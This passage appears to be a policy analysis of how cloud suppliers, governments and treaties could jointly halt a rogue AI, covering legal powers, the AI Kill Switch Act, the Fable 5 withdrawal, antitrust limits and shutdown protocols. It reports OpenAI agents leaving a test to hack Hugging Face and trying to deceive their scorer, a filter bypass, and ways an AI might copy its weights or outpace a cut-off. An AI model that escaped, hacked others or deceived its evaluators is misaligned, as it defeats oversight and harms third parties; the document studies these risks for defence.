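When every supplier must refuse, C is the time the slowest one takes to decide. Suppose n suppliers decide independently, all eventually refuse, and each takes two days on average. Suppose also that a supplier's chance of deciding in the next hour stays the same however long it has deliberated. The last one then decides after an average of 2 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) days.

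| Suppliers | Average wait for the last | Chance that all decide within five days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 days | 92% |
| 3 | 3.7 days | 77% |
| 10 | 5.9 days | 42% |
| 50 | 9.0 days | 1% |

These times assume that all the suppliers start deliberating at once. If each of ten suppliers waited for the one before it, they would take 20 days on average. Each might well wait, because a supplier in an assurance game wants to know before committing that the others will also refuse. Asking them all to decide by the same deadline would save about two weeks in this example.

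### Plans for regaining control

Since 2025, RAND, Apollo Research (an AI safety organization) and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (a British think tank) have all published work on responding to a loss of control over AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) builds on that work. It divides incident management into detection, verification, response and recovery, and concentrates on catastrophic incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly but still possible.

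Gruetzemacher recommends different responses depending on whether an AI is deliberately undermining human control. If it is, he wants governments to isolate particular systems first, then shut down networks and deny the AI computing power, and in the worst case cut off electricity and shut down factories despite catastrophic side effects. If people have lost control by accident, for example because many AI systems are interacting too fast for people to follow, he prefers automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading.

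The Hugging Face attack would be hard to classify under this scheme, though it was far less severe than the incidents he has in mind. OpenAI calls the agents' actions an unintended byproduct of trying to solve their tasks, which sounds accidental. But the agents also worked around obstacles and tried to deceive the scorer, as an adversary would. Responders might have to choose a plan before knowing which kind of incident they faced.

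He leaves detection, verification and geopolitics largely outside his framework, arguing that a response should work even if detection and verification work badly. Hugging Face's lockout supports this argument for a firm defending its own servers, but in a joint refusal, detection, verification and geopolitics may take the most time. Preparing for a shutdown's side effects, as he proposes, could still speed up the decision, because leaders will authorize a shutdown more readily if they expect its harm to be manageable. Stocks of food and medicine, for example, would make cutting power less dangerous.

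Gruetzemacher also distinguishes containing an AI from eliminating the threat. The inequality covers only containment, because dormant copies could still restart if suppliers resumed service too soon.

### Whether an AI needs hours or weeks

One side of the dispute holds that a capable AI will act before anyone meets to respond. The Hugging Face attack gives this view some support. After reaching the internet on July 8, the agents took about 32 hours to break into the application hosted on Modal, while OpenAI took more than 12 days to learn what they had done. Gruetzemacher accepts that some incidents could move faster than people can make decisions. Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence and said it might be the last one.

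This view assumes that the AI can get hold of its own weights and that suitable hardware is already available somewhere. The attack tested neither assumption, because the agents used outside machines as relays and storage while their models kept running on OpenAI's servers. The attack shows how fast agents can break into other companies' systems, but not how fast an AI could move itself there.

The opposing view is that an AI needs hardware, money and human allies to operate at a scale that matters, and that acquiring them takes weeks and leaves traces. Running 1,800 copies of the large open model in the earlier estimate would take 29,000 chips, or 58 small hosting firms if each could spare 500 chips. If each firm had only a 5% chance of noticing something odd, there would be a 95% chance that at least one noticed. Running 180 copies would take six firms, and the chance would fall to 26%.

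Both views can be right, at different scales. A single copy of that model needs two ordinary servers, which somebody can rent in minutes, and a data center can send out its weights in minutes too. No joint refusal would be fast enough to prevent that, so prevention would depend on the owner's security. A coalition has a better chance of stopping an AI from growing from one copy to thousands.

The slower view also assumes that someone will understand the traces and act on them. OpenAI's agents left tens of thousands of messages on one of the company's own servers. Staff saw the first signs of a message board around May 26 but didn't connect their agents to the attack until eight weeks later. If an AI had started securing outside supplies on May 26 and needed six weeks, it would have finished on July 7, the day OpenAI resumed its hacking tests.

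## Legal powers to order a cut-off

A government order can shorten the wait for the last supplier to cut off the AI, because firms that must obey don't need to trust one another first. In the first section's example, cloud firms A and B operate in state X, and firm C operates in a rival state, Y. Suppose each firm would refuse to serve the suspect AI with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The chance that all three refuse is 0.6³, or about 22%. If X orders A and B to refuse and they comply, the chance rises to 60%, because only C might still serve the AI.

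X cannot give orders to C, so the original problem remains between the two states. If Y distrusts X's motives, the order might even make C less likely to refuse, but the coalition would be worse off only if C's chance of refusing fell from 60% to below 22%. Inside X, a firm that expects an order may wait for it before acting, since obeying an order is legally safer than suspending a customer on its own judgment.

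### Nine hours to withdraw Fable 5

The US order against Anthropic in June 2026 shows how quickly a government can compel a company to act. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, with filters that passed requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers.

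On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised a concern about the model with senior officials, according to media reports that Nolan (2026) summarizes. Amazon's researchers had used a series of prompts to get information about cyberattacks that the model was supposed to withhold. The administration also reportedly worried about unauthorized Chinese access.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an official who said the administration spent hours early the next day, Friday, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", without giving details. The written directive did not come until 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access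 to Fable 5* (2026). Users lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., about nine hours after the call and less than five after the letter.

CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive barred only foreign nationals and did not itself order this general shutdown. The ban applied wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic, which had no way to tell them apart from its other users.

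The government has not published the directive or stated its legal basis, according to Perez. An executive order from the week before set up a voluntary scheme for giving officials early access to new models, but explicitly did not authorize mandatory approval. Officials complain in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic failed to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity, apparently the same one, and did not take the matter seriously.

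Anthropic considered the bypass narrow and already known, and also objected that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a legal process "grounded in technical facts". Cybersecurity experts later disputed Amazon's alarm, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The blogger thezvi argues in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that the supposed bypass was just the request "fix this code". He still thinks the White House needs the power to take a model offline for a good reason, but believes Anthropic could plausibly have won in court. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's view that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for using it.

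Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated bypass, and the government lifted its restrictions in stages. Fable 5 was back worldwide on July 1. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes this as the start of "a fragile truce".

The order cut off access to a running AI partly by accident, because Anthropic could not check users' nationality. If it had been able to, Americans could have gone on using both models. A similar order would not affect copies that an American customer ran on rented American servers without foreign users. The dispute ended because Anthropic could fix the specific fault officials had identified. If they had instead been concerned that the model was acting against human control, a new filter might not have satisfied them.

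### What the AI laws cover

Perez looked for better legal foundations in 40 laws, standards and company policies written for AI. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something or to be able to stop it. Only three, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to an AI system in operation. The other four are narrower. One Californian law, for example, requires a developer to cancel a customer's license within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the function that labels AI-generated content. None of the 40 documents covers the servers, the chips or the power supply, three of the six places where Perez says someone could halt an agent.

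Perez also studied how often anyone stops a harmful AI in practice. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near misses, contained 1,480 incidents in May 2026. He used 80 to develop his method and had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. After he removed incidents in which AI was incidental, 1,213 remained, and in 972 of those (80%) nothing stopped the system.

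| What stopped the AI | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Its developer or operator withdrew it | 76 |
| A government agency ordered it | 58 |
| A court ordered it | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| An automatic safeguard inside the system | 32 |

Infrastructure providers accounted for 14% of the 241 stops. These were not necessarily joint refusals, since the category also includes cases in which a single platform acted alone.

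The two models often disagreed. They gave the same answer about what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but "nothing" was such a common answer that they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46 on that question and 0.32 on whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez resolved the disagreements using rules he had set beforehand and his own judgment. He also checked 24 of the harder cases on which both models agreed, and changed five. The finding that nothing stopped the system in 80% of incidents holds up fairly well, because the share is 83% among the incidents that both models classified identically. But a database of harms will contain few cases in which somebody stopped the AI in time.

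Perez judged that 632 incidents could in principle have been stopped, but that either legal authority (506 cases) or technology (126 cases) was missing. This split depends heavily on deepfakes and similar content, which he classified as legal gaps by rule, so it may be weaker evidence for giving governments more power than it seems. Technology was missing in 30 of the 35 cases involving autonomous systems, but most of those were vehicles and robots. A suspect AI in the cloud may have more in common with the legal gaps, because the owner of a rented server already has the technology to switch off an AI running on it.

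### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on July 23, 2026. Congress had not passed it when Perez completed his survey in October. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it by then.

The July 13 draft of the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover any company that operates an AI developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Such a company would have to be able to stop the AI from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down.

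The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred outside testing:

- Someone or something sabotaged a lawful instruction to shut the AI down.
- The AI did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
- The AI hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
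- The AI pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by obtaining its own weights without permission.

The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. It could also go to a federal appeals court. It would have to preserve the weights, and the department would check that it had carried out the order. The fine for disobeying would be up to $20 million a day. That is about 11% of Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so the fine alone might not persuade a company of that size to obey. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order.

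The draft has large gaps. Its exclusion for testing might cover the best-known incident of that summer, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a structured test, although government lawyers could reply that the agents had left the test environment. A model that a company uses only internally is exempt because the company doesn't offer it to anyone. A new model might also be exempt because it has no past revenue. Fable 5, for example, earned nothing in 2025. The Secretary could close some of these gaps, because the bill lets the department update the definitions every year.

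The bill does even less about suppliers because, as Perez notes, its orders go to the company operating the AI, not to whoever provides the computing power. A cloud firm that resells a model, as Amazon does with Claude, might count as an operator if it earned enough from the model, but a firm that only rents out servers would not. The Secretary also could not act before an incident happened. Perez adds that the orders have no time limit and no conditions for resuming service.

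Rep. Ted Lieu argues that AI has moved from answering questions to taking actions, so the government needs "the clear authority and process" to shut down a rogue model. His office also points to the FRONTIER Act, a separate House bill that would require developers to assess and report on advanced models before release, while the Kill Switch Act would cover what happens after release.

Kevin Frazier and Lisa Klaassen object to such proposals in general. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), they call it "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when. The draft answers the first two questions for the companies it covers, but the objection about when the switch would be used is persuasive. An AI that pursues an unintended goal could be anything from a program copying its own weights to a chatbot that flatters its users, so the Secretary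 would have a great deal of discretion.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could use the bill quickly enough to stop an intrusion. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he also warns that companies would do the legal minimum, that officials could abuse the power to silence an information service, and that American law "does not govern Chinese systems". He is right about Chinese systems, and no American statute can fix that. The fear of abuse is also reasonable, but the government stopped Fable 5 without this bill and never explained its legal basis for doing so. A statute with defined incidents and a right of appeal might restrain officials more than they are restrained now.

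Reason also reports concerns that the bill was a hasty reaction to the Hugging Face attack. The draft's date suggests otherwise, because it precedes Hugging Face's disclosure of the attack on July 16. Other critics worry about the shutdown function itself. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares it to a 1990s encryption chip with built-in government access, and argues that it would make critical infrastructure less secure. *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, goes further, as its title suggests. An attacker who learned to imitate a shutdown order could turn off a hospital's AI, and Perez wants any such order to carry proof of the sender's identity and authority.

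### American emergency powers, layer by layer

General laws reach some suppliers that the AI laws leave out. Most US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Once the President declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the Treasury can forbid Americans to deal with a named foreign person or company. If a foreign front company rented servers for a suspect AI, a single listing would require every American cloud firm and bank to drop it immediately. The law is poorly suited to cutting off an American customer. It also exempts informational materials, and that exemption helped opponents of a TikTok ban win in court in 2020.

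In August 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, software that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments. The code-hosting site GitHub and other American companies quickly cut off what they controlled, but the core programs kept running on computers around the world. In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not block the parts that nobody could alter or control, because they were nobody's property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions four months later. If an AI runs on rented servers, the Treasury can sanction the customer renting them, but copies on hijacked devices might raise the same legal problem as Tornado Cash.

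The Defense Production Act of 1950 could apply to chips and servers inside the United States. It lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense, which includes protecting critical infrastructure. Under Commerce Department rules, an allocation order can forbid a company to use particular facilities or services. The government could therefore order a cloud firm not to run the AI, and the act protects companies from paying damages for obeying. The government normally uses the act to obtain goods, so a developer would probably challenge an order to shut off an AI. Congress also has to renew the allocation power periodically.

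The Communications Act of 1934 lets the President close wire communication facilities, but only during a war or when one threatens. The President can close radio facilities in any national emergency, so satellite links may be easier to close than cables. Either power could isolate a running AI, but it would also cut off everything else that used the same facility. According to Reason magazine, the backers of a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" abandoned it partly because it would have given the government so much control.

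Electricity law mostly exists to keep the power on. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department order power plants to run and utilities to deliver electricity during a shortage. In May 2025, the department used it to keep a Michigan coal plant open. A newer provision, section 215A, is a more promising basis for a cut-off. If the President declares a grid security emergency, such as a cyberattack on the grid, the department can order protective measures for 15 days at a time. The department could perhaps use this power to disconnect a data center whose AI was attacking the grid, but probably not if the AI was attacking other targets, such as hospitals.

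Texas has come closest to requiring a physical off switch for data centers. Under a 2025 law, new users that draw at least 75 megawatts need equipment that lets the utility disconnect them when the grid operator has to cut demand. In an emergency, the operator can also tell large users to reduce their consumption or switch to backup generators. The equipment could disconnect a data center running a suspect AI, but the law allows its use only to protect the grid, and an AI on backup generators would keep running.

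Congress can also write a law against a single target. In 2024 it banned app stores and hosting firms from serving TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, with fines of up to $5,000 per American user. TikTok went offline in January 2025, the day before the deadline, and returned within a day, after Donald Trump, who was about to take office, promised the companies that they would not face penalties. Apple and Google restored it to their app stores only in February, after receiving assurances from the Attorney General. The threat of fines made competing suppliers cut off TikTok together, and officials' assurances were enough to make them restore it. The law took effect nine months after Congress passed it, which would be far too slow for a suspect AI.

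### Powers in Europe and Asia

Several other governments can act under their AI laws, as Perez describes.

| Law | What officials can order, and when | Does it reach a running AI? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The Commission can make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where necessary | Only through the developer |
| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Any central agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body | Yes, if someone has built the shutdown function |
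| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | The responsible agency can require suspension or recall after a serious incident | Yes |
| China, rules on generative AI (2023) | Regulators can suspend a service in serious cases or if the provider refuses to correct a violation | The public service, but not private copies |
| China, rules on human-like AI (2026) | Regulators can stop a service on similar grounds, and providers must limit or stop it themselves if they find a major security threat | The same |

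In the EU, a developer that disobeys faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, 3% would be about $2 billion. But the fine doesn't stop copies that are running under somebody else's account. Korea's law covers users as well as developers, and both must comply unless they have good cause not to. However, the minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function.

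China's government may have more power to cut off an AI than its AI rules spell out. The 2023 rules let the internet regulator call on other agencies to take technical measures against services from abroad, and the country's Cybersecurity Law allows temporary restrictions on network traffic in a particular area. The state also owns the three main telecom carriers. If Beijing wanted to cut off an AI on its own territory, it could therefore probably do so faster than Washington could.

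### Orders that cross a border

Courts sometimes issue orders meant to apply worldwide. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order that Google remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide. A federal court in California then blocked the order's enforcement in the United States. Perez notes that in a similar case in 2019, the EU's highest court declined to require worldwide removal.

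Using legal powers against a company can also provoke retaliation from another country. In September 2025, the Dutch government used a 1952 law on the availability of goods to give itself a veto over major decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, because it feared the company would move technology and production out of Europe. A Dutch court separately suspended the company's Chinese chief executive. Within days, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packaged most of its chips, and carmakers in several countries warned of shortages or cut production. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

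The Dutch law would not stop a running AI, since it exists to keep goods available and Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and appliances. But the case shows that controlling a company's headquarters gives a government little power over its foreign sites. If the United States ordered American cloud firms to cut off an AI in their data centers abroad, the host countries could order the local staff to keep it running.

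### When competition law forbids a joint refusal

A supplier may generally choose its own customers, so Amazon could drop a suspect AI by itself without breaking competition law, even if doing so broke a contract. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft agreed to drop it together, a court might treat this as a group boycott. American courts are strictest when competitors jointly refuse to deal with a rival and control something the rival needs to compete. The big cloud firms fit that description closely, because they hold most of the world's AI computing power and sell AI models of their own. A company that wins such a case can collect three times its losses.

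Good intentions are a weak defense in antitrust cases. In 1941, the Supreme Court ruled against clothing makers who refused to supply shops that sold copied designs, even though the makers said they were fighting piracy. In 1978, it rejected engineers' claim that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Suppliers that said they were protecting the public from a dangerous AI could expect the same skepticism, especially if the evidence was disputed and they gained customers from the cut-off.

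Agreements between suppliers that don't compete, such as a cloud firm and a utility, carry less risk because American courts weigh their benefits against their harm. A short suspension of only the accounts that were attacking other customers would also be easier to defend than an indefinite boycott of a developer. EU law similarly forbids agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those whose benefits outweigh the harm and reach consumers.

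Suppliers can take some joint steps with little antitrust risk. American antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust problems. Competitors may also jointly ask the government to act, a right the Supreme Court recognized in 1961. Three cloud firms could therefore compare logs and petition for an order. Amazon did roughly this on its own in June 2026. If the government then orders the firms to refuse service, the antitrust risk largely disappears because they are no longer acting by private agreement.

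The government can also use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors. If the Attorney General finds that no approach less harmful to competition would work, the participants gain a defense against antitrust claims. They can gain a defense against breach-of-contract claims too if they acted during an emergency. The Federal Emergency Management Agency set up such an agreement for medical supplies in 2020. It held a public meeting on the draft in May, and the agreement took effect in August, after the pandemic's first wave in the United States had passed.

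## Agreeing on triggers and shutdown procedures in advance

Suppliers that want to jointly refuse service to a suspect AI would have to agree on the terms before an emergency to avoid a similar delay. Perez found that none of the 40 AI laws, standards and policies he surveyed fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when service may resume. A workable protocol needs at least eight parts. The rules in the table are examples.

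| Part | Problem it addresses | Example rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Suppliers argue about what counts as an emergency | The AI breaks into other customers' systems |
| Evidence | Most alarms may be false | Two tests that use different data must agree |
| Who declares it | The first supplier to speak up may lose a customer | A panel of five people from outside the suppliers decides |
| Authentication | Somebody could forge the order | Three of the five must sign it |
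| Sequence of halts | The AI copies itself while suppliers act one by one | All suppliers block large outgoing transfers at once, then stop the servers |
| Confirmation | A supplier may cheat or overlook a copy | An auditor checks customer records within a day |
| Preservation | Cutting the power can destroy evidence | Operators save logs and memory first |
| Restoration | The halt may end too early or never | Service returns in stages after a test the panel has named |

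### Pledges that bind once enough others sign

An assurance contract, a pledge that takes effect only when enough parties have signed it, would keep suppliers with conditional promises from waiting for one another forever. In the earlier example, ten suppliers each gain 100 from a cut-off and lose 20 by refusing. Without a contract, a supplier can expect to gain from refusing only if it thinks each of the others is at least 84% likely to refuse. Under an enforceable contract that binds only if all ten sign, a supplier that signs gets 80 if the others sign too and loses nothing if they don't, so it can sign without trusting them.

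A supplier that values the cut-off at less than 20 won't sign the contract. If the contract needs every supplier to sign, one such supplier blocks it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force because 44 specific countries must ratify it and several, including the United States and China, have not. The Paris climate agreement needed only 55 countries that together produced 55% of the world's emissions, and it took effect in less than a year, though each country could choose its own target.

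Suppliers could set a similar threshold, such as 90% of the computing power in a region. The contract would then take effect more easily, but more firms could free-ride, and the AI might need only one firm outside the contract to keep running.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose 1 AI system in 1,000 is dangerous, and a test flags 95% of the dangerous systems and 1% of the harmless ones. Among 100,000 systems, the test would flag 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged systems, or about 9%, would be dangerous.

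A second test of the same quality helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first test's. The table shows the share of alarms that are real.

| Share of systems that are dangerous | After one test | After two tests agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 47% |

Requiring both tests catches 90% of dangerous systems instead of 95%. Tests are also rarely independent. If both rely on the same logs, an AI can evade both by falsifying them. Nobody knows what share of systems is dangerous, so a panel should be skeptical of any stated probability.

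A 9% chance of danger can justify a halt. A halt is worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is real, multiplied by the harm the halt would prevent, exceeds the cost of halting. At 9%, the harm must be about 12 times the cost. Stopping 3,000 rented chips for a week costs about $1.5 million, so it would have to prevent about $17 million in harm, which a single attack on a hospital group might cause. Withdrawing all of Anthropic's models for a week costs about $1.3 billion, so it would have to prevent about $15 billion in harm.

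### Small steps first, and payment for mistakes

The response can therefore grow with the evidence. After a first alarm, suppliers could stop the AI from renting more servers and sending out very large files, while leaving it running for its customers. If a second test confirmed the alarm, they could suspend the accounts involved, and only after that every account. The first step may warn the AI or its operator, so it should also make escape harder, which a warning letter would not do.

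Compensation makes mistakes easier to accept. Suppose each suspension of a harmless system costs $1.5 million. If suppliers suspended every system that failed one test, they would owe about $1.5 billion for the 999 false alarms, or $15,000 for each of the 100,000 systems. If they suspended only those that also failed the second test, about ten harmless systems would lose service, and the bill would fall to $150 per system. A small fee on hosting contracts could finance a fund to cover that. The fund should also repay suppliers for lost revenue, since cartels that had agreed on compensation in advance were less likely to collapse. It should pay developers only after investigators find that the alarm was false, because otherwise careless developers would profit from causing alarms.

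### Trading halts on stock exchanges

American stock exchanges have had automatic halts, called circuit breakers, since the crash of 1987. Under the current rules, trading in all stocks stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The first two halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of the session.

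The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020, and the index did not fall 13% on any of them. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had worked as intended.

China's experience was much worse. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute trading halt at a 5% fall and a full closure at 7%. The market hit both limits on the first day. Three days later it hit them again and closed within half an hour of opening, and regulators then suspended the scheme. Because the two limits were so close together, many traders apparently rushed to sell before the market closed. The operator of a suspect AI would have a similar reason to rush copies onto other servers if it saw a cut-off approaching. This is a reason to leave a wide gap between the first warning and the full halt, and to block transfers at the warning stage.

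### Load shedding on power grids

Britain's automatic load shedding works in stages. The grid normally runs at 50 hertz. If the frequency falls to 48.8, relays disconnect about 5% of demand, and further stages can disconnect up to 60% in England and Wales. In August 2019, the first stage cut off about a million customers, which was enough to stabilize the grid.

The same event showed that disruption can continue after a shutdown ends. Dozens of trains had shut down automatically because of the low frequency, and many could not restart until a technician reached them. A hospital that loses its AI during a false alarm might also need hours to restart its systems after the supplier restores service.

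Automatic relays can also be too slow. In September 2016, storms damaged power lines in South Australia, and the state then lost its main connection to the rest of the country. The frequency fell too fast for load shedding to work, and the whole state lost power.

Unlike suppliers, grids and exchanges can measure one number that everyone accepts. A frequency of 48.8 hertz means the same thing to every utility. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests using measurable abilities, such as autonomous replication, as triggers for a halt, but says they still need significant work before use. Limits on computing power are ready now, but computing power indicates how big an AI is, not what it is doing. The most promising automatic triggers are probably narrow events that a supplier can see on its own machines, such as an account attacking other customers.

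### Chip licenses that expire

In 2024, CNAS proposed that chips require a license that expires, according to Axios. Stopping the chips would then require no agreement, because they would stop unless those who wanted the AI to continue got the license renewed.

Suppose two states each have a 60% chance of deciding, independently, that a dangerous AI should be stopped. If stopping it requires both states to act, the chance that they do is 36%. If the chips instead need both states to renew their licenses, either state can stop the AI by declining, and the chance rises to 84%. But if each state also has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to stop a harmless AI, requiring both renewals raises the chance of a needless halt from 1% to 19%.

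A state that can shut off its rival's chips by withholding a signature also has a powerful weapon. Neither X nor Y is likely to give the other that power over chips used by its military or banks. Each could instead license only its own chips, but then a state that wanted to protect its AI would renew the licenses.

The hardware is another obstacle. CNAS says today's versions of the technology need hardening against attempts to bypass it, and that countries would have to coordinate to put it in every advanced chip. If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* notes that monitoring existing chips requires physical access, while remote checks could be enough for new chips designed for the purpose. The length of the license also affects how quickly the AI stops. If renewals fall at random times, a week-long license has three and a half days left on average when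 somebody raises an alarm. An hourly license would stop the AI much sooner, but a short failure of the renewal service would stop every other chip as well.

### Signing the order and carrying it out

A protocol that lets one official stop an AI is fast, but it is easy to abuse and its orders are easy to forge. Suppose five officials each hold a digital key for signing orders. Each key has a 5% chance of having been stolen, and each official has a 20% chance of being unreachable when an alarm comes.

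| Signatures required | Chance that thieves could forge an order | Chance that enough officials are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 94% |
| 5 | less than 0.0001% | 33% |

Requiring signatures from three of the five officials is a reasonable compromise in this example, but if all five use the same software, they may lose their keys at the same time. Signatures also prove only who approved the order, not that the evidence behind it is true.

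Suppliers then have to act in this order: block outgoing transfers, save the logs and the contents of memory, stop the servers, and cancel the passwords that let leftover programs send emails or payments. They all need to begin in the same minute, as in a botnet takedown.

Someone outside each firm should confirm that the AI has stopped running there, since even OpenAI at first overlooked a running version of its own model in July 2026. Investigators need the AI's weights to find out what went wrong, but someone could restart the AI from any stored copy. One answer is to encrypt the stored copy and divide the key among several parties.

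Restoring service also needs rules. Perez notes that current provisions for stopping AI include almost nothing on the kind of staged, evidence-based return that Fable 5 had. An AI that had hidden its intentions might pass any test it recognized, so the panel might reasonably allow it back only with fewer permissions.

### Promises that AI companies have made

Companies have already adopted some of these parts, mostly for their own models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed as developers rather than as cloud providers. Each company sets its own thresholds, and none promised to stop serving somebody else's AI.

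The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include the same three companies (Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI), comes closer to a joint procedure. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. That could help them trace an attack to an AI sooner, but the agreement doesn't oblige members to act on what they learn.

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a fuller procedure. If a developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the developer pauses certain work, and other developers learn of the failure and pause related work. They all resume only after meeting safety conditions. In one version, a single auditor tests several companies' models, and all of the companies pause if any model fails. But the scheme relies on developers to pause their own work, and one that disputes the result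 could keep its model running on rented servers. Dario Amodei's September 2026 proposal for coordinated capability checkpoints has the same limit. As Perez points out, it concerns the pace of development and leaves open how to stop a system already in operation.

The newest arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary. Companies agree to monitor their models, give an internal team the power to check the controls, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed at a December 3 meeting to hire the auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in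 place by January 31, 2027.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies will not share a government-appointed auditor or a testing method, so two auditors could reach different verdicts on similar models. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, points out that the accord also sets no deadline for telling regulators about an incident. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, three of the five largest owners of AI computing power, did not sign, although they host much of what Anthropic and OpenAI run.

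### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments that describe the channel almost identically, apart from their names for the technology. Neither statement defines an incident or promises a response. In November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) still said that talks in Shenzhen would create the channel. Neither government appears to have announced by early December that the channel was working.

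Governments would also need to know about incidents before they could report them over a hotline. Delo notes that no US federal law requires AI developers to tell the government about safety incidents. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides oversight among several agencies, and many of its best technical experts work at institutes that can't demand access to a company's models. Both governments could therefore first learn of an incident from the news.

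At Shenzhen, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this. Relations have since become more tense. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reports that on December 1 China accused Washington of "smearing" its business environment, though the two presidents still expected to meet in Miami later that month. An incident channel is most useful if it keeps working during such disputes, but nobody has yet tested whether it would.

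### A draft treaty with deadlines

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out much more specific draft rules for the two countries. They would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a sixth the size of the illustrative run in the first section, and require every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored facility. A country that receives a complaint would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If the treaty's council called for an inspection, the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. The head of the technical body could tighten some limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval.

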